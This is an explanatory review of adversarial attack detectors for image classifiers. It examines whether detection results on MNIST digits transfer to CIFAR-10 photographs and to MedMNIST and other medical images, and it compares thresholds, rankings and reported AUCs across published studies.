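# Do adversarial detection results on handwritten digits predict performance on medical images?

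## What detectors and purifiers do, and what it means for a result to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns each image to one of several classes, such as "pneumonia" or "normal". Detectors and purifiers are safeguards that leave this network unchanged. A detector scores each input and flags it as adversarial when the score crosses a threshold. A purifier alters the input to remove any adversarial change before the classifier receives it. Researchers first tried many of these methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and later proposed some of them for medical imaging. Whether the digit results are useful to a hospital depends on what the tests measured and which findings one expects to hold for medical images.

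### An attack on a chest X-ray

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained a network to tell chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from X-rays with no finding. It classified 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly. After the attack altered those images, it classified none correctly, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%. The team judged the changes imperceptible to people. The attack had the same effect on their classifiers for retinal photographs and skin lesions, which had been right on 91.0% and 87.6% of unaltered images. In these tests the researchers had full access to the network under attack. When they instead altered the X-rays using a separately trained network of the same design, the original network's accuracy still fell to 15.1%.

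The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attack may change each pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, allows a change of one level per pixel. Finlayson and colleagues used a budget of 0.02, which would be about five levels on this scale. Budgets for digit images are often far larger.

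The experiments on detection draw on a handful of attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error, and moves all pixels in the harmful direction by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

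Here x is the clean image and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is about the true label. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this with many smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes many small steps, commonly starting from a random point within the budget, and pulls the image back inside the budget after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats PGD as the strongest gradient-following attack.

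The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), sets no fixed limit on the size of the change in its best-known form. It searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong by minimising the sum of two terms: the squared distance between the altered and original images, and a penalty that shrinks as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. The Boundary attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs the least access, because the attacker only has to submit images and read the final label. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

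These attacks leave perturbations of very different sizes, which affects comparisons between detectors. On MNIST, Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change per pixel of 0.042 for FGSM, 0.0036 for the Boundary attack and 0.0022 for Carlini-Wagner. A detector that catches FGSM images may therefore have had a much larger perturbation to detect. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of Carlini-Wagner that caps the change to each pixel, so its "CW" results are not directly comparable with those of the original attack.

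### Scores, thresholds and flags

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. The detector in *MagNet* (2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, trained only on clean images. Its score is the reconstruction error, which is larger for images unlike the training data. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) runs the classifier on the image as received and on a "squeezed" copy with fewer brightness levels or smoothed pixels, and uses the difference between the two predictions as the score. The kernel density detector measures how close an input lies to clean training images of the same class. Other detectors are classifiers trained on clean and adversarial images. Someone has to choose the score threshold for each detector.

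A detector decides whether an image has been attacked, while a purifier alters the image to remove the attack. A purifier applied to every input needs no threshold, but it also changes the images of patients whom nobody has attacked. The same operation can be used for both purposes. Xu and colleagues found that squeezing an attacked image often restores the correct label, which is purification, and they also used disagreement between the model's predictions before and after squeezing to flag attacked images.

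Researchers measure detection with the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the AUC (area under the curve). Suppose a detector gives four clean images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial images the scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If it flags every image that scores above 0.45, it catches three of the four adversarial images, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Here that happens in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5. Medical papers often also report an AUC for the diagnostic classifier, which measures how well it separates sick patients from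 healthy ones, not how well a detector separates adversarial images from clean ones.

Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images. If a network correctly labels 95 of 100 clean X-rays, but only 91 after a purifier processes them, the purifier has reduced clean accuracy by four points. The corresponding drawback of a detector is false alarms, which can be frequent even when its AUC is high. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a department that processes 1,000 genuine X-rays a day would have to deal with 50 false flags daily, even if it is never attacked.

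All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knows. A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attack tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found that detector-aware attacks could evade all of them. They treat the detector-unaware test as a minimum, because a detector that fails it will also fail the harder detector-aware test. Passing it does not show that a detector would pass the harder test. The common label "white-box" does not specify which kind of attack a study used. Ma and colleagues call their attacks on medical images white-box because the attacker has full access to the classifier, but these attacks are detector-unaware.

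### The images

| Dataset | Content | Number of images | Size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey, 10 classes | 70,000 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of objects, colour, 10 classes | 60,000 | 32 × 32 |
| MedMNIST, two-dimensional part | 12 sets of biomedical images, grey or colour | 708,069 | 28 × 28 in the standard version |
| ChestX-ray14 | Frontal chest X-rays | 112,120 | 1,024 × 1,024 |
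| Kaggle diabetic retinopathy set | Retinal photographs, colour | Over 80,000 | High resolution |
| ISIC archive, as Ma and colleagues used it | Photographs of skin lesions, colour | 18,971 | 224 × 224 after cropping |

MedMNIST falls between handwritten digits and full-size medical images. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank every image from existing biomedical collections to the size of an MNIST digit, so that researchers without medical training could test algorithms quickly. The chest X-rays, which come from ChestX-ray14, went from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 28 by 28, leaving one pixel for roughly every 1,300. The skin images started at 600 by 450 and the retinal photographs at 1,736 by 1,824. Yang and colleagues also simplified some tasks that became too hard at the smaller size, for instance by merging "normal" and "benign" into one class in the breast ultrasound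 set. A detector that works on MedMNIST has therefore worked on medical images that lack most of the detail a radiologist would use.

However, the name no longer indicates a single image size. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) lists versions of the two-dimensional sets at 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side, and *Combinatorial Network-Based Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Image Analysis* (2026) trains and tests on the largest. "Full-size" is also a loose term for the clinical sets, because Ma and colleagues crop every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. The cropped image still has 64 times as many pixels as a digit, but far fewer than the hospital's original.

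### Four meanings of "it transfers"

Take a detector that does well on MNIST. Someone who says that it transfers to chest X-rays may be making any of four claims.

Method transfer means that a method still works after it is refitted on new data. For X-rays, refitting includes training a classifier on them, rebuilding the detector from them and choosing a new threshold. The refitted detector is evidence of transfer if it catches most attacks at a false alarm rate a clinic could tolerate, provided the attacks fool the new classifier. It is evidence against transfer if, after a careful refit, it performs near chance or catches attacks only by flagging a large share of clean images. Carlini and Wagner found such a failure. Two detectors that learn from adversarial examples caught about 98% of attacked digits, but on the photographs in CIFAR-10 they caught 70% with a false alarm rate of 40%. The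 result for feature squeezing is less clear. At false alarm rates of about 5%, Xu and colleagues report detection of 98% on MNIST and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Whether a method still works after a 13-point drop depends on its use, so researchers need to set the required level of performance before they run the test.

Ranking transfer means that methods keep the same order on new data. Researchers rely on it when they screen detectors on digits and take only the best ones on to clinical images. Detectors could all do worse on X-rays and still keep their order, or all work there but rank differently. Testing for ranking transfer requires running several detectors on both datasets. A similar order on both supports the claim, and reversals too large to be sampling noise refute it. Comparing only a few detectors provides little evidence, since two equally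 good detectors would keep their order by luck half the time, and four would do so once in 24.

The attacks also have to match, because the ranking of detectors can change with the attack, even on a single dataset. On skin lesions, Ma and colleagues compared a detector that uses coarsely rounded features from inside the classifier with one that uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure computed from the distances to an input's nearest neighbours. The detector using rounded features had a higher AUC against FGSM (0.865 versus 0.648) but a lower one against BIM (0.893 versus 0.954).

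Settings transfer means that thresholds and other settings chosen on one dataset still work on another. It is evidence of settings transfer if an unchanged threshold gives nearly the same detection rate and false alarm rate on the new dataset. AUC cannot show this because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If all eight scores in the example above increased by 0.4, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the old threshold of 0.45 would flag every clean image.

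The same attack can lower a detector's score on one dataset and raise it on another. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (Venkatesh and Steinbach, 2022) measured how densely a batch of images lies among the training images, where clean batches score around 1. Under the Boundary attack, the score fell to between 0.11 and 0.22 on MNIST but rose from 0.83 to 10.12 on PathMNIST, the colon tissue images in MedMNIST. The measure separates attacked from clean batches on both sets, which supports method transfer. However, a rule fixed on digits to flag low density would have missed the attacked tissue images. Image size cannot explain the reversal, since both sets were 28 by 28 pixels.

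Weight transfer, the most literal claim, means that a detector trained on one dataset works on another without retraining. An AUC well above 0.5 on the new images, with the detector's learned parameters frozen, would support it. An AUC near 0.5 would refute it, and one clearly below 0.5 would mean that the detector tends to score clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. The experimenter may still choose a new threshold, so weights can transfer even when settings do not. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528, so a detector that reads MNIST pixels directly cannot accept the larger image until someone shrinks it and removes the colour. A failure under these conditions is only weak evidence against method transfer, because retraining might fix it.

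The literature also uses "transfer" in two other ways. Adversarial examples "transfer" when images made to fool one network also fool another, as with the X-rays that Finlayson and colleagues prepared on a second network. Ma and colleagues use "detection transferability" to mean that a detector trained on one attack recognises other attacks on the same dataset. Their detectors did so with an AUC of 1.00 on retinal, chest and skin images, but the training and test examples came from the same underlying pictures, and no detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

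## The same detectors on digits and on small photographs

The photographs in CIFAR-10 are only slightly larger than MNIST digits, but they show trucks, aeroplanes and animals against varied backgrounds. Researchers have tested many detectors on both datasets, training a new classifier and refitting the detector for each. The results are evidence of whether a method transfers from digits to photographs and, where one team compared several detectors, whether their ranking does. None of these tests uses medical images, but if a method works on digits and fails on small photographs, there is little reason to expect it to work on X-rays.

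### Ten methods tested again in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers under common conditions. They had to rebuild seven of the methods because the inventors had not released their code. Their classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of clean digits and 91.5% of clean photographs. For the detector-unaware tests, they used the version of their own attack that seeks the smallest squared change, and aimed for a particular wrong label. Some of the inventors had used weaker attacks, such as FGSM or the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Under the stronger attack, six of the ten methods did much worse than people had believed, even though the attacker ignored the detector.

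Eight of the methods score images, and the table gives their results against attacks made without knowledge of the detector. The other two alter the image, and one of them, a simple blur, undid 80% of the attacks on digits.

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms |
| A second network trained on clean and attacked images | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms |
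| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | No rate given | 81% caught, 28% false alarms |
| Principal components of the pixels | Works | No detectable difference |
| Principal components of the inner layers, first stage | 62% caught, 37% false alarms | 56% caught, 40% false alarms |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Fails on sets of 100 | Fails on sets of 10,000 |
| Kernel density | Works | Fails |
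| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught | 95% caught |

Carlini and Wagner trained the detectors in the first two rows using attacked versions of the MNIST training images, then tested them on attacked digits that were not used in training. The first detector missed few attacks, and the classifier still labelled half of those correctly. Both detectors did much worse on CIFAR-10, about which their inventors had made no claims.

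The detector in the third row caught 99% of photographs attacked with FGSM or JSMA, but only 81% of those attacked with Carlini-Wagner, at a false alarm rate of 28%. So when one paper reports success on digits and another reports failure on photographs, the difference may be due as much to the attacks as to the images. Carlini and Wagner used the same attack on both datasets, which avoided this problem, although the classifiers still differed.

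Two methods failed on both digits and photographs. The detector that uses principal components of the inner layers works in stages and accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, so false alarms accumulate. The full detector flagged 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean photographs. The statistical test could not distinguish a set of attacked images from a set of clean ones. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that failure on MNIST may be more informative than success.

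### The blank border of the digits

The detector based on principal components of the pixels worked on MNIST for a reason that had little to do with attacks. Principal component analysis describes images by the directions in which they vary. The first component is the pattern of pixels along which the training images differ most, and each later component captures less of the variation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 components. The detector's inventors had noticed that adversarial images had unusually large weights on the last components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that clean and attacked digits had similar weights on the first components but clearly different weights on the last.

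They then looked for the cause. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. Because these pixels hardly vary, the last components consist mostly of them. The final 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. An attack that spreads small changes over the whole image leaves slightly positive values at the border, because a pixel at zero can only become brighter.

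Suppose an attack raises a corner pixel from 0 to 0.01, a change too small for a person to see. If that pixel is zero in every clean digit, 0.01 is unlike anything in the training set, and a component that tracks the pixel will show it. A program that only checked the border for values above zero would catch many of the same attacks. The detector could not pick up this change in a photograph, where corner pixels take every possible value.

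Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images on any of the components, and they concluded that the detector is specific to MNIST. Refitting cannot fix this failure, because the property the detector measures does not exist in the new images.

### Kernel density

The failure of kernel density detection is harder to explain. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed this detector on the assumption that an attacked image lies some way off from the genuine images of the class it now appears to belong to. It computes

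K(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

φ(x) is the list of values that image x produces in the classifier's last hidden layer, and x₁ to xₙ are the training images of the class that the classifier assigns to x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A training image contributes 1 to the sum at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance σ, and about 0.0001 at distance 3σ. K(x) is high when x has many close neighbours in its assigned class, and the detector flags images with a low K(x). Carlini and Wagner's paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make K(x) grow with distance. Both the bandwidth and the threshold have to be chosen for each dataset.

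Feinman and colleagues followed a few digits through the steps of a BIM attack. Each digit's density among images of its true class fell and its density among images of the wrong class rose, so the digit was moving from one class towards the other. The two densities usually crossed around the step where the label changed. The detector works as long as the digit stops before it reaches the region where real images of the wrong class lie.

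Detection results on digits do not seem to carry over even to small photographs. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector caught their attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the attacked photograph had a higher density score than its original in 80% of cases. By this measure, it looked more typical of its wrong class than the original did of its true class. A rule that flags low densities would therefore tend to flag the clean photographs first.

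According to Carlini and Wagner, the detector succeeds on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that works on a network's features, and earlier work had shown that a very similar classifier defends MNIST well. Its failure on photographs probably has to do with the choice of layer. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found attacks harder to detect from features closer to the classifier's output. Once an attack has made the classifier classify a cat as a dog, the features in the late layers resemble those from an unaltered photograph of a dog.

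If so, a detector that also uses the earlier layers should do better. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, built one that finds the nearest clean training images at every layer and records their class. A cat image altered to be classified as a dog tends to have cats as neighbours in the first layers and dogs in the last, and the detector flags sequences of classes that are rare among clean images. It reached an AUC of 0.95 against Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. This result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the two studies used different experimental set-ups.

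Feinman and colleagues had reported almost the opposite result for kernel density. In their experiments, 92.4% of photographs attacked with a Carlini-Wagner method had a lower density than the originals. But they used the variant that changes as few pixels as possible, and its perturbations were large, with an average length (the square root of the summed squared changes) of 2.70, compared with 0.169 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifiers also differed. Feinman and colleagues' network classified 82.6% of clean photographs correctly.

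Even their own figures show a weaker signal on photographs. When BIM stopped at the first wrong label, the density fell for 98.0% of digits but only 76.4% of photographs. The kernel density score can work on photographs when perturbations are large, but it is misleading when they are very small. To interpret later studies of the same score on medical images, readers need to know how large the perturbations were.

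### Dropout uncertainty, which did better on photographs

Feinman and colleagues proposed a second detector in the same paper, and it did better on photographs than on digits. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. The detector leaves it on after training, runs the classifier on the same image many times and measures how much the predictions vary. In Carlini and Wagner's version, the uncertainty is

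U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

where F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run, and both averages are over 30 runs. If every run gives the same answer, U is 0. If half the runs put all the probability on "3" and the other half put it all on "8", the first term is 1, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.5. The detector flags images with high uncertainty.

With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of digits attacked with FGSM or JSMA and flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 75% of digits and 95% of photographs. Carlini and Wagner called the second figure surprising but did not report the false alarm rate next to it, so the 20-point difference may partly reflect where the threshold lay on each dataset. Still, the result shows that digits are not always the easier case. Screening detectors on MNIST against this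 attack and keeping only those above 90% would have eliminated the one that did best on CIFAR-10.

The result also depends on how far the attack goes. Feinman and colleagues compared a BIM attack that stops at the first wrong label with one that continues far beyond it. On photographs, the shorter attack raised the uncertainty in 83.4% of cases and the longer one in only 4.0%. The longer attack had moved the images to where the classifier was consistently wrong, so its predictions varied less than before. Kernel density, by contrast, caught more after the longer attack, which lowered the density for 98.8% of photographs.

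Because the two scores fail in different places, Feinman and colleagues combined them in one detector. Its AUC was higher on digits than on photographs for four of their five attacks. With FGSM, for example, it was 0.906 on digits and 0.722 on photographs. The exception was the long BIM attack, with an AUC of 0.821 on digits and 0.954 on photographs.

### Feature squeezing and its thresholds

Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image, can need very different thresholds on two datasets. In the short note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the same filter on both datasets, replacing each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 2 if all the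 probability moves to other classes.

They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with six variants of Carlini-Wagner and added 6,000 clean images. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on half of these images and measured performance on the other half.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| Chosen threshold | 0.1147 | 0.7423 |
| Detection rate | 99.3% | 95.3% |
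| False alarm rate | 1.7% | 20.3% |
| Clean accuracy of the classifier | 99.5% | 78.3% |

The AUC of 0.871 is evidence for a weak form of method transfer. The score still separates most attacked photographs from clean ones, but at the chosen threshold it flags one clean photograph in five as attacked.

The thresholds did not transfer. The digit threshold of 0.1147 would have flagged at least 20.3% of clean photographs, because lowering a threshold can only add flags. Xu and colleagues did not measure the actual rate, but it would probably be much higher. Suppose the classifier gives a clean photograph a 90% probability of being a truck, and 84% after the filter is applied. The truck class loses 0.06 and the other classes gain 0.06 between them, so the score is 0.12 and the digit threshold flags the image. The threshold chosen for CIFAR-10 would flag it only if the filter moved about 37 points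 of probability. The filter rarely moves even six points on clean digits, but it might often do so on photographs, especially when the classifier is unsure to begin with.

Xu and colleagues attributed the poorer result on CIFAR-10 to the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of clean photographs. They argued that its predictions were unstable and that squeezing could change them a great deal even without an attack. Their longer *Feature Squeezing* paper partly tests this idea. It used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.8%, and the AUC rose to 0.957, against 0.994 on MNIST. The gap between the datasets shrank from 12 points to fewer than 4. However, the paper also combined several squeezers and tested more attacks, so the better classifier may not account for all of the improvement. On ImageNet, the AUC was 0.942 even though the classifier's first choice was right for only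 68.4% of images, which also counts against accuracy as the whole explanation.

The longer paper traces the remaining gap to two attacks, FGSM and BIM. On photographs, the combined detector caught only 21% of the successful FGSM attacks and 55% of the BIM attacks, compared with 100% and 98% on digits. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes than the detector's squeezers can undo. The detector caught at least 98% of the successful Carlini-Wagner attacks of every variant on photographs. For the variant that changes the fewest pixels, detection was lower on digits (91% and 94% for two choices of target label) than on photographs (98% and 100%). Each rate comes from only about 50 images, so the small differences mean little, but the drop against FGSM is far too large to be chance.

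The same paper also gives thresholds for the 2 by 2 median filter alone. Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images in the training half would exceed it, which gave 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.1296 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1472 on ImageNet. The thresholds for the two photographic datasets are nearly equal, although the images differ in size and the classifiers in accuracy. The threshold for digits is nearly 400 times smaller. Settings might therefore transfer between some datasets, but digits were a poor choice for setting them. Even on MNIST, the threshold for this filter differs by a factor of 40 between the note (0.1147) and the paper (0.0029), because Xu and colleagues had changed both the classifier and the rule for choosing the threshold.

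### Do detectors keep their order?

In Xu and colleagues' comparison of individual squeezers, the best one on MNIST was the worst of the eleven settings they tried on CIFAR-10. It turned every pixel black or white, and it detected 90% of successful attacks on MNIST but only 1.3% on CIFAR-10. Digits are almost black and white already, so rounding the pixels removes the perturbation and leaves the digit intact, but it destroys a colour photograph. The median filter was second on MNIST, with 87%, and first on CIFAR-10, with 84%.

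They also compared feature squeezing with MagNet, the autoencoder-based detector, at equal false alarm rates. MagNet did better on digits, detecting 92% of attacked images compared with 69% for feature squeezing, but feature squeezing did better on photographs, with 61% compared with 50%. The inventors of one of the methods ran this comparison, and the ranking could have reversed by chance.

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested four detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. It also tested three of them on ImageNet. Two of the four detectors measure features inside the classifier, one using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the other the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average of a class, adjusted for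 how widely the class spreads. The third, ACGAN, is the detector that Wang and colleagues proposed, which relies on a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. The fourth, Rojas's own, trains ten small "student" networks to imitate a larger "teacher" on clean images and flags inputs on which they fail to match it.

Rojas measured the AUC only up to a false alarm rate of 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.200 and a random one 0.020. A PGD budget that makes a photograph classifier fail barely affects a digit classifier, so the table shows results for each dataset at the smallest budget in the thesis that left the classifier right on fewer than 5% of images.

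| Dataset | Budget | ACGAN | LID | Mahalanobis | Student–teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64/255 | 0.165 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.157 | 0.185 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.155 | 0.054 | 0.096 | 0.046 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Not tested | 0.043 | 0.133 | 0.021 |

The detectors' ranking changes with the dataset. ACGAN ranks last on MNIST, as it did under all 14 attacks that Rojas tried there, but first on CIFAR-10. The student–teacher detector is perfect to three decimals on MNIST but hardly better than guessing on ImageNet. The MNIST results don't distinguish between the other three detectors, because an attack strong enough to fool the digit classifier changes the image so much that they all catch it. Anyone choosing a detector for photographs from these digit results would have rejected the best one for CIFAR-10.

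The results on SVHN show that MNIST isn't easy because its images are of digits. SVHN contains the same ten digits, but in colour photographs, and the four detectors' results on it are spread between 0.067 and 0.185.

Some of the reordering may come from tuning. Rojas tuned the student–teacher detector for each dataset, though only lightly for ImageNet, but mostly kept the other three detectors at their inventors' recommended settings. For SVHN, the ACGAN detector used its CIFAR-10 settings. Random variation in training is a less likely cause. Rojas trained each detector five times on the three smaller datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the results for ACGAN and the student–teacher detector varied by far less than the gap between them. The ImageNet figures, however, come from a single run.

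Rojas also measured how large an FGSM perturbation had to be before the student–teacher score crossed thresholds set for false alarm rates of 1% and 10%. On MNIST and SVHN, the score crossed both thresholds at very small perturbations, well before the attack did much harm to the classifier. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the perturbation had to reach between 8/255 and 16/255, by which point the classifier was already making more mistakes. Rojas concluded that each dataset needs its own threshold, which agrees with the feature-squeezing results from eight years earlier.

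Rojas tested detector-aware attacks, which had defeated all ten methods in 2017, and capped the change to each pixel at 0.1. The attacks failed against every detector on MNIST but mostly succeeded against every detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

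## Studies that test one method on digits and on medical images

Running the same detector on digits and on medical images is the most direct test of whether it transfers, but researchers have rarely done this. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web up to October 2026 found one such study, by Venkatesh and Steinbach, and an older one that pairs digits with medical measurements instead of images. The detectors in both studies mainly check whole batches of inputs, so an alarm means that a batch probably contains attacked inputs but does not identify them.

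### Density and coverage

Venkatesh and Steinbach used two measures that Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) had designed, in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, to check how closely generated images resemble real ones. Venkatesh and Steinbach replaced the generated images with incoming ones and measured where they lie among the classifier's training images.

Density and coverage treat each training image as a point, with similar images close together. Each point is the centre of a sphere just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other training images, so the spheres are small where training images are crowded and large around isolated ones. Density is the average number of spheres that an incoming image falls into, divided by k. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one incoming image.

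density = (1/kM) · Σⱼ Σᵢ [yⱼ lies in the sphere around xᵢ]

coverage = (1/N) · Σᵢ [at least one yⱼ lies in the sphere around xᵢ]

Here x₁ to x_N are the training images and y₁ to y_M are the incoming images. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose five training images lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 2. The sphere around the image at 1 has radius 1, while the sphere around the isolated image at 10 has radius 8. An incoming image at 1.5 falls into four spheres and another at 12 falls into one, so the density is 5/4, or 1.25. Together they fall into all five spheres, so the coverage is 1. If both images were close to 1.5, the density would rise to 2 and the coverage would fall to 0.8. Two images at 20 and 30 would score 0 on both measures.

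Naeem and colleagues proved that the expected density is exactly 1 when the incoming images come from the same source as the training images. In that case, a new image is equally likely to hold any rank among a training image's neighbours, so its chance of being among the nearest k is k/N, where N is the number of training images. It therefore falls into k of the N spheres on average, and dividing by k gives 1. Coverage has no such fixed value because it grows with the number of incoming images.

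### Digits, tissue and CT slices

The study used MNIST and two of the MedMNIST sets, PathMNIST and OrganMNIST. PathMNIST contains 107,180 colour images of nine tissue types. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* explains that these images come from slides of colorectal cancer. OrganMNIST contains 58,850 greyscale images of 11 organ classes from abdominal CT scans. According to *DIAGNOSE* (2022), the dataset's makers cropped these images from the central slices of three-dimensional boxes around the organs.

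Venkatesh and Steinbach held out 2,100 digits, 5,359 tissue images and 4,708 CT slices, and trained a small classifier on the rest of each set. The classifiers were right on 99.2%, 96% and 99.1% of clean images. The researchers then attacked the held-out images with FGSM, at 20 budgets up to 1.0, and with the Boundary attack. Neither attack took the detector into account. For the main results, they computed density and coverage directly from the pixels, with k set to 5, so refitting the detector required only a new set of training images. They used batches of 100 images to estimate how much the density and coverage values vary.

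To imitate a mixed stream of inputs, they replaced part of each held-out set with images from the Boundary attack. The table shows the density as the share of attacked images rises.

| Share of images attacked | MNIST | PathMNIST | OrganMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.007 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 4.92 | 1.86 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 7.91 | 2.29 |

As the share of attacked images grows, density falls steadily on digits but rises steadily on both medical datasets. When all the tissue images were attacked, density was 10.12, which means the average image lay inside about 51 spheres, compared with about four for a clean image.

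### A threshold chosen on digits

Someone who had seen only the MNIST column might choose to flag any set with a density below 0.9. On digits, this rule classifies all four sets correctly, flagging only the three that contain attacks. On tissue, it misclassifies all four, because it flags the clean set, which has a density of 0.83, and misses every attacked one. On CT slices, it classifies the clean set correctly but misses all three attacked sets.

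The method also works on medical images, but not with the settings used for digits. For feature squeezing, only the size of the threshold differed between digits and photographs. Here the direction also differs, so a rule that flags only low density would fail at any cut-off.

A better rule would first measure the density of clean images from the new dataset, then flag any batch whose density is too far above or below that value. With a tolerance of 0.15, it would flag all nine attacked sets in the table. Setting the reference value requires clean medical images but no attacked ones. The rule could still miss batches with a small share of attacked images, because density is an average over images. A set with 10% attacked digits would score about 0.92, well within the tolerance.

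The density rules can also fail against FGSM, even on digits. As the budget grows, the density of attacked digits rises above the clean value, returns to it at a budget of about 0.38 and then falls below it. The rule "below 0.9" would therefore miss FGSM at any budget under 0.38, although it detects the Boundary attack on the same images. The two-sided rule would also fail close to 0.38. Coverage could help there because it returns to its clean value at a smaller budget, 0.28.

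Density under FGSM rose to a maximum of 4.56 on tissue images. On CT slices it peaked at 1.17 and fell to 0.22 at the largest perturbation budget, much as it did on digits. CT slices behave like tissue under the Boundary attack and like digits under strong FGSM, so whether the images are digits or medical does not fully explain the difference.

### Why the direction reverses

Venkatesh and Steinbach explain the FGSM results by where the attacked images end up. A small perturbation moves them further into the region the training images occupy, so they fall into more spheres and density rises. A larger one pushes digits and CT slices out of that region, and density falls. Attacked tissue images stay close to the clean ones. As the perturbation grows, the classifier assigns more of them to a single class, and Venkatesh and Steinbach argue that this confines them to a small region where many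 spheres overlap.

The grouping of attacked tissue images in one class cannot fully explain why their density does not fall. At budgets above 0.55, the classifier also assigns most attacked digits to a single class, the digit 8, yet their density falls. Density computed from pixels also does not depend on the predicted class. The study does not establish why the pixels of attacked tissue images stay near those of the training images.

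Venkatesh and Steinbach do not separately explain the results for the Boundary attack, although it produced the clearest reversal. If the attacked images were clustered in a small region, density should rise and coverage should fall, as in the example with two images near 1.5. The CT slices fit this pattern, since coverage fell from 0.34 to 0.24 when all images were attacked, but for tissue the reported coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.65.

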